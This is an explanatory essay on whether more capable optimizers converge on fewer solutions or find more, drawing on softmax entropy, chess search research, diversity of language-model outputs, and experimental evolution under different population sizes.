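# Do more capable optimizers converge on fewer solutions or discover more options?

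## What counts as an option, and how to count them

An optimizer is a system that searches a set of options for ones that score well on some objective. A chess program looking for a winning move is an optimizer. In a looser sense, the term also covers an engineer who wants a cheap bridge that will stand, bacteria evolving in the presence of an antibiotic, and a language model that learns to write answers people like. An optimizer's capability is how high it reliably scores on a stated objective with a given budget of time, money or computation. As capability grows, an optimizer may settle on the same few solutions every time, or it may find options that weaker optimizers never reached. Which of these happens affects how well anyone can predict a capable agent, and it matters for proposals for satisficers, which are agents that stop at a "good enough" option.

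The word "option" covers several different things, which is the only reason two sound observations about skill seem to conflict. Chess players should grow more alike as they improve, because there are many ways to play a game badly and few ways to play it perfectly. But skill should also add options, because an engineer who looks at a river sees ways of bridging it that a novice does not.

### Reachable, considered and chosen

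An agent's reachable options are everything it could produce in a realistic number of tries. In *Everyday Lessons from High-Dimensional Optimization*, johnswentworth notes that even a small footbridge has at least thousands of adjustable variables, and a large project has millions if not billions. If just a thousand of those variables had two settings each, there would be about 10³⁰¹ possible designs. A novice drawing at random could in principle hit on the best one, but almost certainly wouldn't in a realistic number of tries, so it isn't one of the novice's reachable options.

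Considered options are the ones the agent examines before it chooses. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, reserve the word "option" for a representation of an action that the agent treats as a candidate. They distinguish this from what the agent can physically do. Someone who thinks of visiting the Rijksmuseum tomorrow, unaware that it will be closed, is considering something impossible. People can also fail to consider actions that are possible, which probably does them more harm. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) observe in *Option generation in decision making* that too narrow a picture of a problem can keep a person from ever evaluating the promising options.

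Chosen solutions are what the agent finally outputs. Because the agent may answer differently each time, they are naturally described as a probability distribution over repeated tries. Outcomes, such as a win or a draw, are the results of those choices, and they can be far more uniform than the choices. In tic-tac-toe, all nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides then play perfectly, so a perfect player can open anywhere. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into a grid of seven columns, only the centre opening forces a win. The number of openings available to a perfect player therefore depends on how many tie for best.

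The two observations are compatible because a gain in capability can expand an agent's options and also make its choices more concentrated. Every chess player has the same legal moves in a given position, and skill affects which one they choose. In the river example, skill expands the set of designs an agent can reach before it chooses among them.

The number of options also depends on whose choices are compared. If ten architects each have a different favourite design and always submit it, each architect is predictable, but the group produces ten designs. Ten players who each pick evenly from the same ten openings have identical habits, but nobody can predict which opening a player will choose in a given game. Agreement between one agent's repeated tries is therefore separate from agreement between different agents of equal skill, and neither measures the effect of capability. Measuring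 that effect requires comparing the same kind of agreement in weaker and stronger agents.

### Entropy and the effective number of options

Comparisons like these need a number for how spread out a distribution is. The usual one is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. Entropy is zero when one option takes all the probability, and it reaches ln n when n options are equally likely. Its units are not intuitive, so ecologists, who face the same problem when they count species, often convert it into the effective number e^H. This is the number of types that a perfectly balanced collection would need in order to be equally diverse, as *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains.

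A plain count of the options that ever occur gives a rare option the same weight as a common one, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) notes for species. If an agent picks one option 97% of the time and three others 1% of the time each, the plain count is 4, but the effective number is about 1.18, which is much closer to what an observer would experience. The plain count is still useful for studying what an agent can reach at all, because the rare options are then the interesting ones. Measures such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, exist to detect them.

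### Why choice narrows on a fixed menu

Suppose an agent chooses from a fixed set of options, picking option i, which has value Uᵢ, with probability proportional to exp(βUᵢ). In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) derive a slightly more general rule from axioms about the cost of processing information. The agent starts with prior behaviour p₀(x) and ends with p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(βU(x)). At β = 0 it keeps its prior behaviour, and as β grows without limit it always picks the best option. If the prior is uniform, the rule reduces to the simple form.

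Write Z for the sum of exp(βUⱼ) over all the options, so that pᵢ = exp(βUᵢ)/Z. Substituting this into the definition of entropy gives

H = ln Z − β E[U]

where E[U] is the average value of the agent's choices. Two standard derivatives complete the argument. The derivative of ln Z with respect to β is E[U], and the derivative of E[U] is Var(U), the variance of the value of the chosen options. Hence

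dH/dβ = E[U] − E[U] − β Var(U) = −β Var(U)

A variance is never negative, so for β at or above zero, entropy never rises as β grows. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove this result in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* for temperature, the inverse of β, which controls how random a language model's output is. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove the same formula in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*.

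β measures optimization pressure, that is, how strongly choice concentrates on the highest-scoring options. It doesn't measure capability, so the concentration at high β doesn't prove that capable agents converge. As Mattei and Loureiro stress, changing β never changes which option ranks first. If U stands for the agent's own estimates, a chess player who rates a blunder highest will play it more consistently at a higher β. With accurate estimates, a higher β does raise the average score, but never above the score of the best option already available. An agent can also become more capable without any change in β, by ranking its options better or by finding new ones.

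The even prior matters as well. With p₀ left in, the same steps give

dH/dβ = −Cov(U, ln p₀) − β Var(U)

and the covariance is negative when habit favours poor options. Imagine an agent with two options, worth 1 and 2, that takes the worse one 95% of the time out of habit. Its effective number is 1.22 at β = 0. It climbs to 2 at a β of about 2.9, where the pull of value exactly cancels the habit, and only then does it sink towards 1. A creature of bad habits becomes less predictable before it becomes more so.

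The theorem also does not apply when an agent makes a series of choices and applies the pressure to each one separately. Language models usually work this way, choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that produces just two tokens. The first is nearly a coin flip, 51 to 49. If the model chooses the likelier first token, the second is also nearly a coin flip; otherwise the second is 99% certain. Raising β makes the model choose the likelier first token more often, which leaves the second less certain. As a result, the entropy of the whole sequence rises over part of the range. The effect in this example is small. The effective number rises from about 2.87 at β = 2 to 2.94 at β = 10 before it falls for good. Whether the effect is ever large in real language models is an open question.

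### What new options do

The larger gap in the argument is that it assumes a fixed set of options, when discovery changes that set. An example with four options, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, is enough to show what can happen.

| Options on the menu | β | Share of choices going to the best value | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 25% | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 64% | 2.6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 95% | 1.2 |
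| 1, 2, 3, 4 and three more worth 4 | 3 | 99%, split four ways | 4.2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and one worth 6 | 3 | 99.7% | 1.02 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and a thousand more worth 1 | 3 | 85% | 3.5 |

The top three rows illustrate the theorem. With β then held at 3, discovering three new options that tie with the old best raises the effective number from 1.2 to 4.2, which is more than the agent had when it chose at random among the original four. Discovering a single new option worth 6 instead lowers the number to 1.02. The agent has more reachable options in both cases, and in the second it also scores higher. Whether new options raise or lower the effective number depends on whether they tie with the best or beat the rest.

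However, new options narrow the choice only if they beat the rest by a large enough margin. A new option worth 5 would leave the effective number almost unchanged at 1.23, because the gap between the best option and the runner-up would still be 1.

In the bottom row, a thousand poor options together take a tenth of the agent's choices and nearly triple the effective number, though the agent picks each one only about once in ten thousand tries. Veličković and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If all values lie within a range δ, then with n options no single option can have a share larger than exp(βδ)/n, so at a fixed β every share shrinks towards zero as n grows. An agent can therefore keep a constant share of its choices on the best option only if β rises at least as fast as the logarithm of n. They saw the effect in a small neural network trained to pick out the largest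 of up to 16 items. The network focused sharply on the right item at that size, but its focus spread towards an even division as they kept doubling the number of items.

So a high effective number can mean that an agent has many excellent solutions, or that it still occasionally chooses from a long tail of bad ones. To distinguish these cases, we also have to look at the scores.

### How finely to count

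All of this assumes that someone has already decided what counts as one option. Kalis and colleagues describe options as a hierarchy. Someone planning a holiday chooses between camping, a cruise and a cottage, then between a cottage in France and one in Germany. At the finest level, researchers have treated basketball throws that differ in speed, angle and spin as separate options. The nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe reduce to three (corner, edge and centre) if rotations and reflections of the board count as the same.

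Entropy-based effective numbers multiply across levels of description, so the effective number of wordings equals the effective number of ideas times a suitably averaged effective number of wordings per idea. Suppose a writer has 2 ideas and 50 ways of putting each, for 100 wordings, and after some training has 10 ideas and 2 ways of putting each, for 20 wordings. The number of wordings has fallen by four fifths, while the number of ideas has risen fivefold. Which count to use depends on its purpose, since neither is the writer's "real" variety.

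Ecologists have tried to avoid having to count two species as either identical or wholly different. One of the axioms in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) is that merging two identical species should leave diversity unchanged. Standard counts go wrong when species are merely similar, because they treat every pair as wholly different. The measure that *How to partition diversity* (2014) builds on takes a table of similarities between types as an extra input and returns an effective number of distinct types. This is an improvement, but researchers still have to choose which kind of similarity to use, and a table based on genes gives a different answer from one based on function.

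With language models, a finding can reverse depending on whether one counts differences in text or in behaviour, and whether one includes failures. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, had models write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. They treated two working programs as the same if both gave identical outputs on every test input. Models with preference tuning, which is further training towards answers that people prefer, showed less variety in wording and syntax than models that had only learned to imitate example answers. But they scored higher on the study's measure of distinct working programs, mostly because more of their programs ran. Among working programs alone, the preference-tuned models had more duplicates.

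Behavioural or abstract measures can also show less variety. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), a language model learned to summarize forum posts and then summarized news articles. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored lower than one trained only to imitate examples on variety of syntax (0.63 against 0.86) and variety of meaning (0.21 against 0.46). The two scored about the same on a measure of logical variety (1.07 against 1.08).

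Variety can also be measured either among answers to one question or across answers to many. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which preference training reduced variety less across different prompts than among repeated answers to a single prompt. The two measures can move in opposite directions because, as Mattei and Loureiro point out, more pressure need not reduce variety once choices are averaged over situations. Suppose an agent picks A over B 55% of the time in one situation and 10% of the time in another, and meets the two equally often. Overall it picks A 32.5% of the time, which gives an effective number of 1.88. Under extreme pressure it always picks A in the first situation and B in the second, and its overall effective number rises to 2.

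## How many moves strong chess players and programs examine, from 1946

Weak and strong chess players with the same legal moves can consider different ones before choosing. *Thought and choice in chess* (1978) is the classic study of this question, translated from a dissertation that the Dutch psychologist and chess player Adriaan de Groot published in 1946.

Between 1938 and 1943 he showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game, asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as if the game were their own, and wrote down what they said. The players ranged from club players to six grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

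Nineteen players studied one position in which White has 56 legal moves. Each considered about five of them on average, and all nineteen together considered only 22. De Groot then compared five grandmasters with five experts, who were strong Amsterdam club players. The grandmasters considered 4.2 first moves on average and the experts 3.4. The grandmasters' deepest lines ran to 6.8 turns and the experts' to 6.6, where a turn is one move by one side. The grandmasters took 9.6 minutes and the experts 12.8, but one very slow expert accounts for much of that gap.

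Skill had little effect on how many moves the players considered, but much more on which moves they considered and chose. Four of the five grandmasters picked the winning move, and none of the experts did. The move gives up a well-placed attacking bishop for a knight, and many of the weaker players never mentioned it.

De Groot thought the difference arose in the first seconds, when a master recognizes what kind of position it is. To test this, he had four players, including himself, look at positions for 2 to 15 seconds and then reconstruct the board. Euwe and de Groot, a master, each scored 93% of the possible points, an expert 68% and a weaker club player 51%. After five seconds with one position, Euwe also mentioned its only winning move. The evidence is weak because de Groot tested only one player at each level and was himself the master, but the gap between master and expert is large.

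### Later tests with people

A comparison of five players with five others is too small to detect a modest difference in search. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (1998), Gobet gave the same position to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four skill levels.

| Level | First moves considered | Positions examined | Average depth in turns | Quality of chosen move (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
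| Masters | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Experts | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Class A | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Class B (weakest) | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Masters examined about as many positions as Class A players but considered half as many first moves, so they examined roughly 18 positions per first move, compared with 9 for Class A players. Masters also kept returning to the same move, while Class A players jumped between moves. The weakest group considered fewer first moves than Class A players, so the number of first moves seems to rise with skill before it falls. These results all come from a single position, and players within each group varied a great deal. For first moves, only the difference between masters and Class A players was statistically significant.

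Searching deeper isn't always a sign of skill. The longest line in the Swiss study, 23 turns, came from a Class A player. Gobet suggests that the player didn't know when to stop because he couldn't judge the positions he was reaching. Someone who can see at a glance that a position is won doesn't need to look beyond it. This may be why, in an earlier experiment by Pertti Saariluoma that Gobet describes, masters examined 52 positions on average while an international master and a grandmaster examined only 23. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) repeated de Groot's procedure on two positions with 22 players, including six grandmasters. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, but the results supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

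Thinking aloud misses whatever a player doesn't put into words. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) instead inferred how people search from the moves they made in a game where two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The study used a computer model that scores a position by the patterns on the board, explores the most promising continuations and sometimes overlooks a pattern. It adjusted the model to best predict each person's moves, then measured how far ahead the adjusted model looked.

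Thirty people played five sessions each. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a turn per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of the average 90-point rating gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Among 1,000 users of a phone app, depth rose by about one turn over a hundred games. These increases are more trustworthy than the absolute depths of around five or six turns, which depend on the model's rule for stopping its search.

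These people were learning a new game, whereas de Groot's experts had played chess for years. This difference may reconcile the findings. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) mention a proposal that better search takes a novice to expert level, and better pattern recognition takes an expert to grandmaster. If so, learners at first notice more and look further ahead, and only later are able to leave most possibilities unexamined.

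### Every move or selected moves

Chess programmers face the same choice. Claude Shannon described two strategies in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A type A program examines every legal move, every reply and so on to a fixed depth, then scores the final positions with a formula that counts pieces and other advantages. A type B program examines only selected moves, but follows forcing lines further and stops only when the position is quiet.

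Shannon expected type A programs to play slowly and badly. With about 30 legal moves in a position, looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions. At a millionth of a second each, which was very optimistic in 1950, that would take more than 16 minutes per move. For contrast, he cited one of de Groot's masters, who had examined 16 lines and 44 positions.

Shannon had no way to skip moves without risk. Later programmers developed one, called alpha-beta pruning, which his own small example can illustrate. White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Higher scores are better for White, so Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, and each White move is worth the lowest of its three scores. In Shannon's example the White moves are worth 1, −7 and −6. The individual scores below are invented to match these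 values.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 6 | 1 |
| B | −7, 3, 5 | −7 |
| C | 2, −6, 8 | −6 |

A type A program scores all nine positions and plays A. With alpha-beta pruning, the program works from left to right as follows:

1. It scores all three replies to A and finds that White can be sure of at least 1.
2. It scores the first reply to B and gets −7. Black can therefore hold B to −7 or lower, so B can't beat A, and the program skips the other two replies.
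3. It scores the first reply to C and gets 2. C could still beat A, so it scores the next reply and gets −6. That rules C out, and the program skips the last reply.

The program has scored six positions instead of nine. In a deeper tree it also keeps track of the best result Black can be sure of, and skips White moves that Black would never allow. (Alpha and beta are the names of these two running scores.)

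The saving depends on the order. If the program had tried Black's best reply to C first, it would have scored only five positions. If it had started with B, then taken C and then A, it would have scored all nine. With b moves at every turn and a depth of d turns, the smallest possible number of final positions is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding half of d up and down. The formula has two main terms because the program has to prove two things. To show that White can get at least a certain score, it needs one good move at each of White's turns but must check every Black reply, which takes b^⌊d/2⌋ final positions. To show that White can't get more, it needs one good reply at each of Black's turns but must check every White move, which takes b^⌈d/2⌉. The position reached when both sides play best belongs to both proofs, hence the −1. For the small tree this gives 3 + 3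 − 1 = 5.

With 35 moves per turn and a depth of 8, the minimum is about 3 million final positions, compared with 2.25 trillion for a full search. A full search limited to 3 million would reach only four turns ahead. Good move ordering can therefore nearly double how many turns ahead a program searches. Ordering moves well takes judgement, because it means guessing the best move before proving it.

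Whatever order the program examines moves in, alpha-beta pruning gives the chosen move the same value as a full search to the same depth with the same scoring formula. It skips only positions that can't change that value.

### Pruning that can lose the best move

Type B selection has no such guarantee. Shannon warned against screening out moves that merely look bad, such as leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, because such moves are often very strong. The bishop exchange that de Groot's weaker players never mentioned is one example.

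Programmers nevertheless preferred type B until the 1970s, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Faster computers and better algorithms then made type A programs stronger, and most programs today are closer to type A with some type B selection. Stockfish, a leading free chess program, combines alpha-beta pruning with riskier shortcuts. It searches less deeply the moves that come late in its ordering, then searches a move again if it turns out better than expected. It may also abandon a line if one player would still be doing well after giving the other a free move. These shortcuts are usually right, but they can make the program miss a good move whose benefit appears only beyond the reduced depth. Stockfish therefore starts with every legal move but searches most of them very little.

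AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, chooses which moves to examine differently. A neural network gives each move a probability before the search starts, and the search spends most of its time on moves with high probabilities or good results so far. If the network gives the best move a very low probability, the search may not reach it in the time available. In a 2018 paper, David Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero didn't necessarily do less computing, because running a large neural network on a position takes far more computation than Stockfish's scoring formula did.

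People also drop lines that look bad. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants made a series of choices that won or lost points, and the best route sometimes required a large early loss. Participants explored several routes in their heads but tended to stop exploring unpromising ones.

In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave chess players problems that had both a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. The familiar solution kept even experts from finding the better one, and their performance fell to that of players about three standard deviations weaker. But the strongest players were the least affected. This is evidence against the idea that skill simply makes players less flexible, although the experiment also shows that the few moves experts consider can leave out an important one.

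Stronger players also seem to be better at deciding when to search. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025), Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the choice of move in positions from 12.5 million online games. People spent longer on positions where a deeper search would help more, and this pattern was clearer among stronger players.

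Considering only a short list of moves lets a player see further ahead, but this helps only if the right moves are on the list. Suppose two players can each examine about 1.5 million final positions, without alpha-beta pruning. If one considers all 35 moves at every turn and the other considers only three, the first sees four turns ahead and the second sees thirteen. But if the second player's list has an independent 5% chance of missing the best move at each turn, it will include every move in the best thirteen-turn line only about half the time. De Groot's experts had lists as short as the grandmasters' and still missed the win.

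## How repeatable evolution is, and how population size changes it

Natural selection has no foresight, unlike a chess player who gives up a bishop for a later gain. It is an optimizer only in the sense that organisms with helpful mutations leave more descendants, so those mutations become more common. How thoroughly it searches depends on N, the number of organisms, and μ, the chance that a particular mutation arises in one organism in one generation. Each mutation arises about Nμ times per generation, so a larger population tries out more of them.

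A larger population also separates good mutations from bad ones more reliably. A new mutation starts in a single organism, which may leave no offspring through bad luck. In a standard formula that Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, use, a mutant with growth advantage s takes over the whole population with probability

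(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

In a population of 10, a mutation that speeds up reproduction by 5% has a 15% chance of taking over, and one that slows it by 5% still has a 6% chance. In a population of 100, the helpful mutation has a 10% chance and the harmful one has about a 1 in 200,000 chance.

Suppose mutations are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next arises, and that every mutation is as likely as its reversal. The formula then implies that a population spends time at each genotype in proportion to exp(2(N − 1)s) in the very long run, where s is the genotype's advantage over some fixed reference. This is Ortega and Braun's choice rule with an even prior and 2(N − 1) in place of β. Larger populations should therefore end up at the best genotypes more often and vary less. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* (Servajean and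 Bitbol, 2023) confirms that long-run results become both fitter and more predictable as N grows. But populations can take extremely long to reach this state, and until then population size has less simple effects.

### Peaks, valleys and the tape of life

A fitness landscape maps each genotype to how well it survives and reproduces. A local peak is a genotype that no single mutation improves, even if a better genotype exists several mutations away. A landscape can have several peaks only if it has sign epistasis, meaning that a mutation helps in some genetic backgrounds and harms in others. For example, two mutations may each be harmful alone but helpful together. A population that acquires them one at a time has to pass through a fitness valley, where its members do worse than before.

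The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could replay "life's tape", the result would be dramatically different. *Replaying the Tape of Life* (Lobkovsky and Koonin, 2012) summarizes his view as saying that evolutionary paths that start almost together soon diverge, because small differences grow exponentially. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, disagreed. *How predictable is evolution?* (Krug, 2015) quotes him: "The evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." Both views allow for many routes, but they conflict about whether those routes lead to a limited set of outcomes. Nobody can replay the history of life, but biologists can start many identical populations of microbes and compare what happens to them.

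### Routes to a resistant enzyme

In 2006 Daniel Weinreich and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that together raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. They built all 32 combinations and measured the resistance of each. A population can acquire the five mutations in 120 different orders, but every step increases resistance in only 18 of them. Only one mutation increased resistance regardless of which others were present, and three reduced it in some combinations.

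Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, calculated the probability that two populations would take the same route. If route i has probability pᵢ, this is the sum of the pᵢ², which would be 5.6% for 18 equally likely routes. Roy got 7.8% by assuming that every mutation that raises resistance is equally likely to come next, and 20.9% by assuming that mutations that raise it more are more likely. About 13 and 5 equally likely routes, respectively, would give the same probabilities.

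Roy then relaxed the rule that each step must be a single helpful mutation. The table uses the assumption that gave 7.8%.

| Permitted steps | Open routes | Same route twice, if the extra steps are 1% as likely as ordinary ones | Same route twice, if they are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single helpful mutations | 18 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Also reversals and neutral mutations | 629 | 6.7% | 1.4% |
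| Also reversals and double mutations | 4,800 | 5.8% | 0.4% |

The percentages apply to the neutral and double mutations; reversals are as likely as other single mutations throughout. When double mutations are rare, the number of reachable routes grows more than 250-fold, but the chance of a repeat falls by only a quarter because most of the new routes almost never occur.

All of these routes lead to the same enzyme, so they differ only in how a population reaches it. The five mutations are a small sample, and an unrepresentative one because biologists already knew they worked together. Franke, Klözer and colleagues (2011) found, in models and in data from a fungus, that landscapes with more sites usually have more open routes to the best genotype, although any particular route is less likely to be open.

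### What repeats in parallel experiments

How repeatable evolution looks in experiments with microbes depends on whether biologists compare fitness, genes or exact mutations. In one set of experiments that Lobkovsky and Koonin review, 115 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* adapted to 42.2 °C, and fitness almost doubled. The mutations tended to fall in a small number of genes or groups of genes with related functions, but the populations shared few exact mutations. *Population size mediates the contribution of high-rate and large-benefit mutations* (Schenk, Zwart and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in 96 populations of *E. coli* that evolved resistance to cefotaxime. Pairs of populations shared 34% of their mutations when the team compared genes, and 11% when it compared exact changes to the DNA.

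Populations do repeat the same mutation when it is far better than the rest. If n helpful mutations are available and their benefits follow an exponential distribution, two populations have a 2/(n + 1) chance of acquiring the same one first. Krug reports that 48 single mutations in Weinreich's enzyme raise cefotaxime resistance, which would make the chance about 4%. But a few of the 48 have much larger effects than an exponential distribution would produce, and in one experiment 10 of 12 populations acquired the most beneficial mutation first. As with the menus of options, repeatability depends on how much better the best option is than the others.

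Gould's position also has some support. In an experiment that began in 1988, twelve populations of *E. coli* have evolved in a medium with little glucose. Only one evolved the ability to feed on the citrate in the medium, after 31,500 generations. Lobkovsky and Koonin explain that this ability depended on earlier mutations that gave no advantage by themselves, so selection did not lead the other populations to it.

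Organisms that are equally fit in one environment can also differ in important ways. Lobkovsky and Koonin describe a study of *E. coli* adapting to glucose in which biologists identified 21 mutations, 18 of them distinct, in five regions of the genome. The mutants all did equally well on glucose, but their fitness varied greatly on other nutrients. They had converged on the objective that selection rewarded, and testing only that objective would have missed their differences.

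### Predictability rises, then falls

Szendro, Franke and colleagues (2013) found in *Predictability of evolution depends nonmonotonically on population size* that larger populations evolve more predictably, but only up to a point. An increase might be expected because chance matters less in larger populations.

The team used measurements from the black mould *Aspergillus niger* with eight mutations, each harmful alone. In about 2,500 attempts, biologists had isolated 186 of the 256 possible combinations and measured how fast they grew. The team gave the missing 70 a fitness of zero, which may make some valleys in the fitness landscape deeper than they really are. It then simulated asexual populations of 128 to about 8 million organisms on this landscape, starting each run several mutations away from the best genotype. It repeated the run many times, recorded each route and endpoint, and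 calculated the entropy of the results.

Entropy first fell as N grew, then rose again. The fall depends on Nμ, the supply of single mutants, and the rise on Nμ², the supply of double mutants. This produces three ranges:

- When N is well below 1/μ, helpful mutations arise one at a time. Whichever one arises first and survives takes over, so repeated runs differ.
- When N is above 1/μ, several helpful mutations are present at once and compete. This competition is called clonal interference. The most beneficial mutation usually wins, so the runs take the same route.
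- When N approaches the scale of 1/μ², organisms with two new mutations appear often enough to matter. Eight sites offer 8 single mutations but 28 pairs, and a helpful pair can cross a valley that would stop either mutation alone. The runs diverge again.

At μ = 10⁻⁵, 1/μ is 100,000 and 1/μ² is 10 billion. These are only approximate thresholds, and the rise can begin well below 1/μ². Szendro and colleagues saw the same pattern on simple artificial landscapes, so it isn't unique to this mould.

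In the middle range, evolution may repeatedly produce a mediocre result. In *Evolutionary advantage of small populations on complex fitness landscapes*, Jain, Krug and Park (2010) simulated a landscape with three sites, where the mutation with the largest immediate benefit leads to a local peak and the other two lead to the highest one. Of the 20 populations of 1,000, 11 got stuck on the local peak, compared with 19 of the 20 populations of 10,000. The larger populations improved faster at first, but after 10,000 generations the smaller ones were fitter on average. Servajean and Bitbol likewise found that the first peak a population reaches is often highest at some intermediate population size, even when mutations are too rare to compete.

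### Crossing one valley

Ochs and Desai worked out how a population comes to cross a valley instead of taking the nearest uphill step. Their formulas apply to a choice between two routes. The values here are invented:

- An uphill mutation speeds up reproduction by 5% and leads no further.
- A valley mutation slows reproduction by 5%, but a second mutation on top of it makes the organism 10% faster than the original type.
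- Each mutation has a rate of 10⁻⁵, and organisms that combine the two routes die.

In a population of 10, the valley mutation can spread to every member by chance alone, and the second mutation may then follow. The population ends on the higher peak 21% of the time. In a population of 1,000, the valley mutation almost never spreads to every member by chance. The few valley mutants usually die out before any of them acquires the second mutation, so the uphill mutation nearly always takes over.

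In a population of 10 million, the valley mutation no longer has to take over:

1. About 100 new valley mutants arise in each generation. Their lines shrink by 5% per generation, so their number levels off at about 100/0.05 = 2,000.
2. The chance that one of the 2,000 acquires the second mutation is about 2,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.02 per generation, or once in 50 generations.
3. Each double mutant has about a 20% chance of escaping early extinction, so a successful one appears about once in 250 generations.
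4. Uphill mutants are spreading at the same time and take about 170 generations to displace the original type. The stock of valley mutants needs about 20 generations to build up, which leaves about 150 generations for a crossing.
5. The chance of at least one success in that time is 1 − e^(−150/250), or about 45%.

The same formulas give the following results for other population sizes.

| Population size | Chance of ending on the higher peak | Effective number of endpoints |
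|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 1.0 |
| 1 million | 6% | 1.2 |
| 10 million | 45% | 2.0 |
| 100 million | 99.8% | 1.0 |

The two endpoints become equally likely at about 12 million organisms, a population nearly a thousand times smaller than 1/μ². Valley mutants survive for many generations, so the two mutations don't have to occur in the same organism at the same time.

As the last row shows, a search that has just become able to reach a better peak gives more varied results, because it finds the peak only some of the time. Once it finds the peak every time, the variety disappears. Ochs and Desai expect this to happen again for wider valleys. Entropy should peak at a population size roughly proportional to 1/μ² for a valley with one intermediate, 1/μ³ for two, and so on, although these populations soon become unrealistically large. On a landscape with many valleys, greater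 search power could therefore make results alternately more and less varied, with no general trend.

### Tests with living populations

Experiments support parts of this account. Daniel Rozen and colleagues (2008) evolved *E. coli* in a complex nutrient broth, in populations of about 500,000 and 25 million. According to Jain and colleagues, the large populations followed similar paths, with rapid early gains that soon levelled off. The small populations varied more, and some reached higher fitness than the large ones. The small populations that did best had often started slowly, as they would if they had avoided a local peak.

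Schenk and colleagues compared 72 bacterial populations of about 2 million with 24 populations of about 200 million over roughly 500 generations. Populations of both sizes acquired about ten mutations, but the large ones had more mutations in common with one another and became nearly 50 times more resistant. The large populations had also faced higher doses, because the team raised the dose as the bacteria adapted, but the team's analysis suggested that the differences came mainly from the supply of mutations.

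The small populations also evolved repeatably, but through different mutations. They more often shared large deletions and duplications of DNA, which arise frequently but help less, while the large populations more often shared rare, highly beneficial changes to single letters of DNA. Many small populations even deleted the gene for the enzyme that large populations improved. Schenk and colleagues calculate that when mutations arise one at a time, a mutation that is 100 times rarer must be 100 times more beneficial to have an equal chance of taking over, but in a population of 200 million it only needs to be twice as beneficial. Small populations can therefore converge on the mutations that arise most often, while large ones converge on those that help most.

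The later loss of predictability has less direct support. In *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance*, van Dijk, Hwang and colleagues (2017) made collections of 100 to 100,000 randomly mutated copies of the gene for Weinreich's enzyme, put them into bacteria and exposed the bacteria to cefotaxime once. When they counted only mutations known to have large effects, the survivors from large collections were less alike than those from small ones. Some carried several mutations and were more resistant than bacteria with a single large-effect mutation, which suggests the larger collections contained rare combinations the smaller ones lacked. But there was no clear trend when they counted all mutations. The copies also started with an average of 1.5 mutations each, so the experiment tested selection among existing combinations rather than the crossing of a valley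 over generations.

Other results don't fit the curve. Van Dijk and colleagues cite an experiment in which populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* adapted to an antibiotic. Genetic diversity was greatest at intermediate population sizes, the reverse of Szendro's pattern. The smallest populations could survive only with mutations of large effect, which limited the variety of mutations they had. In *Population bottleneck has only marginal effect on fitness evolution and its repeatability*, biologists founded populations of sexually reproducing worms with 500, 50 or 5 individuals. After 15 weeks of evolution, they found no significant difference between the three sizes in how repeatable the fitness gains were. The models of Szendro and of Ochs and Desai leave out sexual reproduction, which can combine mutations from different parents.

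### Predictable traits from unpredictable genotypes

Traits can be predictable even when the genotypes behind them are not. Suppose 100 sites in the genome each add one unit to an animal's size when switched on, and selection strongly favours a size of 50. Every population will evolve towards 50, but about 10²⁹ genotypes produce that size. With 10 sites and a favoured size of 5, there would be 252 such genotypes.

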